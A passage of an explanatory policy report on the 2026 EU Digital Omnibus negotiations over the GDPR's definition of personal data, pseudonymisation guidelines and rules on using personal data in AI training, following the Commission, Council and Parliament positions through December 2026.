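Criteria of this kind go out of date, and the 2026 experiments showed how quickly success rates can rise from one model to the next. Yet the Commission's proposal included no review of the criteria in Article 41a, although it provided for a review at least every three years of the template for reporting data breaches and the list of high-risk uses of data. Criteria for typical recipients would also miss unusual recipients, such as a bank that shares a card scheme with the supermarket.

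### The regulators' objections and the case for the change

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed both changes in their *Joint Opinion 2/2026* of February 2026. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that the Commission should not decide by implementing act "what is no longer personal data after pseudonymisation", because such a decision directly affects the scope of EU data protection law. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports a warning from the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, that the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

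The two bodies had argued for a broader reading of personal data in the SRB case and lost on that point five months earlier, so it is fair to ask whether they were continuing the same argument. But the Court's judgments supported them on onward sales, and their objection to Article 41a is sound. An implementing act is supposed to carry out a law, and whether data is personal determines whether the law applies at all. The two bodies had an interest in the outcome, since the obvious alternative to criteria from the Commission is guidelines from the board.

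The think tank CIPL argued for a relative definition in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026). It said that reading "personal data" too broadly does not protect people better and diverts limited compliance budgets from the risks that matter to them. The argument is most persuasive for a research institute that receives coded records it cannot decode. Article 11 of the GDPR spares such an institute most requests from patients, but if the records are personal data, it still needs a legal ground and must document what it does with them.

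The argument from legal certainty is weaker. Under the Commission's text, each holder would have had to consider only its own position, which is simpler than investigating everyone who might receive the data. But the text kept the phrase "reasonably likely", which has caused much of the litigation. Cegedim Santé would have had the same dispute with the French authority under the new wording, because that case depended on what the company's own data revealed.

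### The member states take the change out

In October 2025 Germany had called for the SRB judgment to be written into the GDPR, and it welcomed the Commission's aim. But in its comments of 30 January 2026, included in the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), it took seriously the concern that parts of the proposal misstated the Court's case law. It wanted objective criteria and wording closer to Recital 26, and warned that a careless amendment would create more uncertainty.

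On 20 February Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a compromise that deleted the three sentences, the recital explaining them and Article 41a. Several governments had doubted the new definition because they considered it a "substantial change" to the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*.

In place of the deleted passages, Cyprus proposed explicitly tasking the European Data Protection Board with issuing guidelines on when a person is identifiable and on how to determine whether pseudonymised data "may no longer constitute personal data for certain entities". That phrase comes almost unchanged from Article 41a. The compromise thus accepted that pseudonymised data can be personal for one holder and not for another, but left regulators, rather than the Commission, to work out the details. Controllers would remain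 "fully responsible" for their own assessments. The legal effect would be modest, since the board can already issue guidelines on any question about the GDPR and was already preparing some on pseudonymisation.

Some of the support for the deletion came in governments' written comments in March. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed keeping the current definition as the Court interprets it. Poland also welcomed the deletion but remained open to a solution that left the definition unchanged.

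Business federations from eleven countries, including Poland, protested in a joint statement on 16 March, warning that the Council was putting some of the package's most important simplification goals at risk (B9+, 2026). The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) recommended rejecting the whole package, partly because of its provisions on AI development and on access to people's devices.

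The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), is dated 15 April. Several governments had asked Cyprus to take more account of the joint opinion. A Council explanatory note lists a new Article 29a of the GDPR among the changes concerning pseudonymisation. Another compromise followed in May.

By then, critics on the other side were saying that the Council had given the regulators too much say. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) accused it of producing a reform that "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves interpretation to the authorities whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The complaint has some basis, because the authorities had read the law more strictly than the Court did in the SRB case. But their guidelines do not bind the courts, which can correct them, as the Court did in that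 case. An implementing act by the Commission would have been harder to overturn, because a court would have had to find it unlawful.

The governments did not agree before the summer. Cyprus withdrew the text from a meeting of the member states' ambassadors on 26 June because too few governments supported it (Tar, 2026, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*). According to the Czech association AAVIT, the signatories of a joint appeal warned against rushed negotiations and incomplete solutions. Ireland took over the chair from Cyprus in July.

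### The Council's position of 21 October 2026

On 21 October, under Ireland's Council presidency, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. White says the accompanying amendment outlines standards for pseudonymisation so that organisations know how to comply. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also reports new wording to clarify the term.

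Keeping the definition means that the Scania and SRB judgments still govern the broker's sale to the bank, and the broker needs a legal ground for it. A research institute that cannot decode a hospital's records can still rely on the SRB judgment, but it has to argue from case law and the board's guidelines because the article will not mention its situation.

The Council did loosen the rules for AI developers, but in a different way. The Commission had acknowledged in its proposal that an AI model may retain personal data from its training, as the European Data Protection Board concluded in 2024, contrary to Hamburg's earlier view. It therefore proposed to confirm that developers may rely on their legitimate interests to process personal data, and to tolerate leftover sensitive data, such as health details, under certain conditions, rather than exempt models from the GDPR by definition. A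 developer that found such sensitive data in a model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, for instance because the model would need re-engineering, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's answers.

The Council's position also allows the use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb objects most to this part, calling it "digital expropriation" (*AI*). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) sums up the position as more AI training and less data protection. If the data remains personal, however, people keep rights over it that they would have lost under a narrower definition. The Commission's proposal included an unconditional right to object to the use of one's data for AI, although an objection made after training does little about what the model has already memorised.

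### A divided Parliament

The European Parliament had not adopted a position by early December 2026. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely preserves the safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties text had proposed. A few days later, Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member and one of the lawmakers leading the work, said that the reform should not amend the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). She also warned that further delay could weaken the legislation.

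Kaljurand speaks for only part of the Parliament. noyb's *Ranking* grades members by their attitude to privacy, based on more than 1,000 amendments they tabled to the GDPR and cookie provisions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) criticised the reform in July for its weak evidence and rushed process. On the anniversary of the Commission's proposal, a large coalition of civil society groups urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

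Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December that the Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split in its largest group, the European People's Party. Nordic business organisations used the pause to propose seven amendments. The Parliament must settle its position before it can start talks with the Council on a final text. Since the Council has already rejected the new definition, members who want to revive it would have to win a majority in a divided Parliament and then persuade the Council to reverse its decision.
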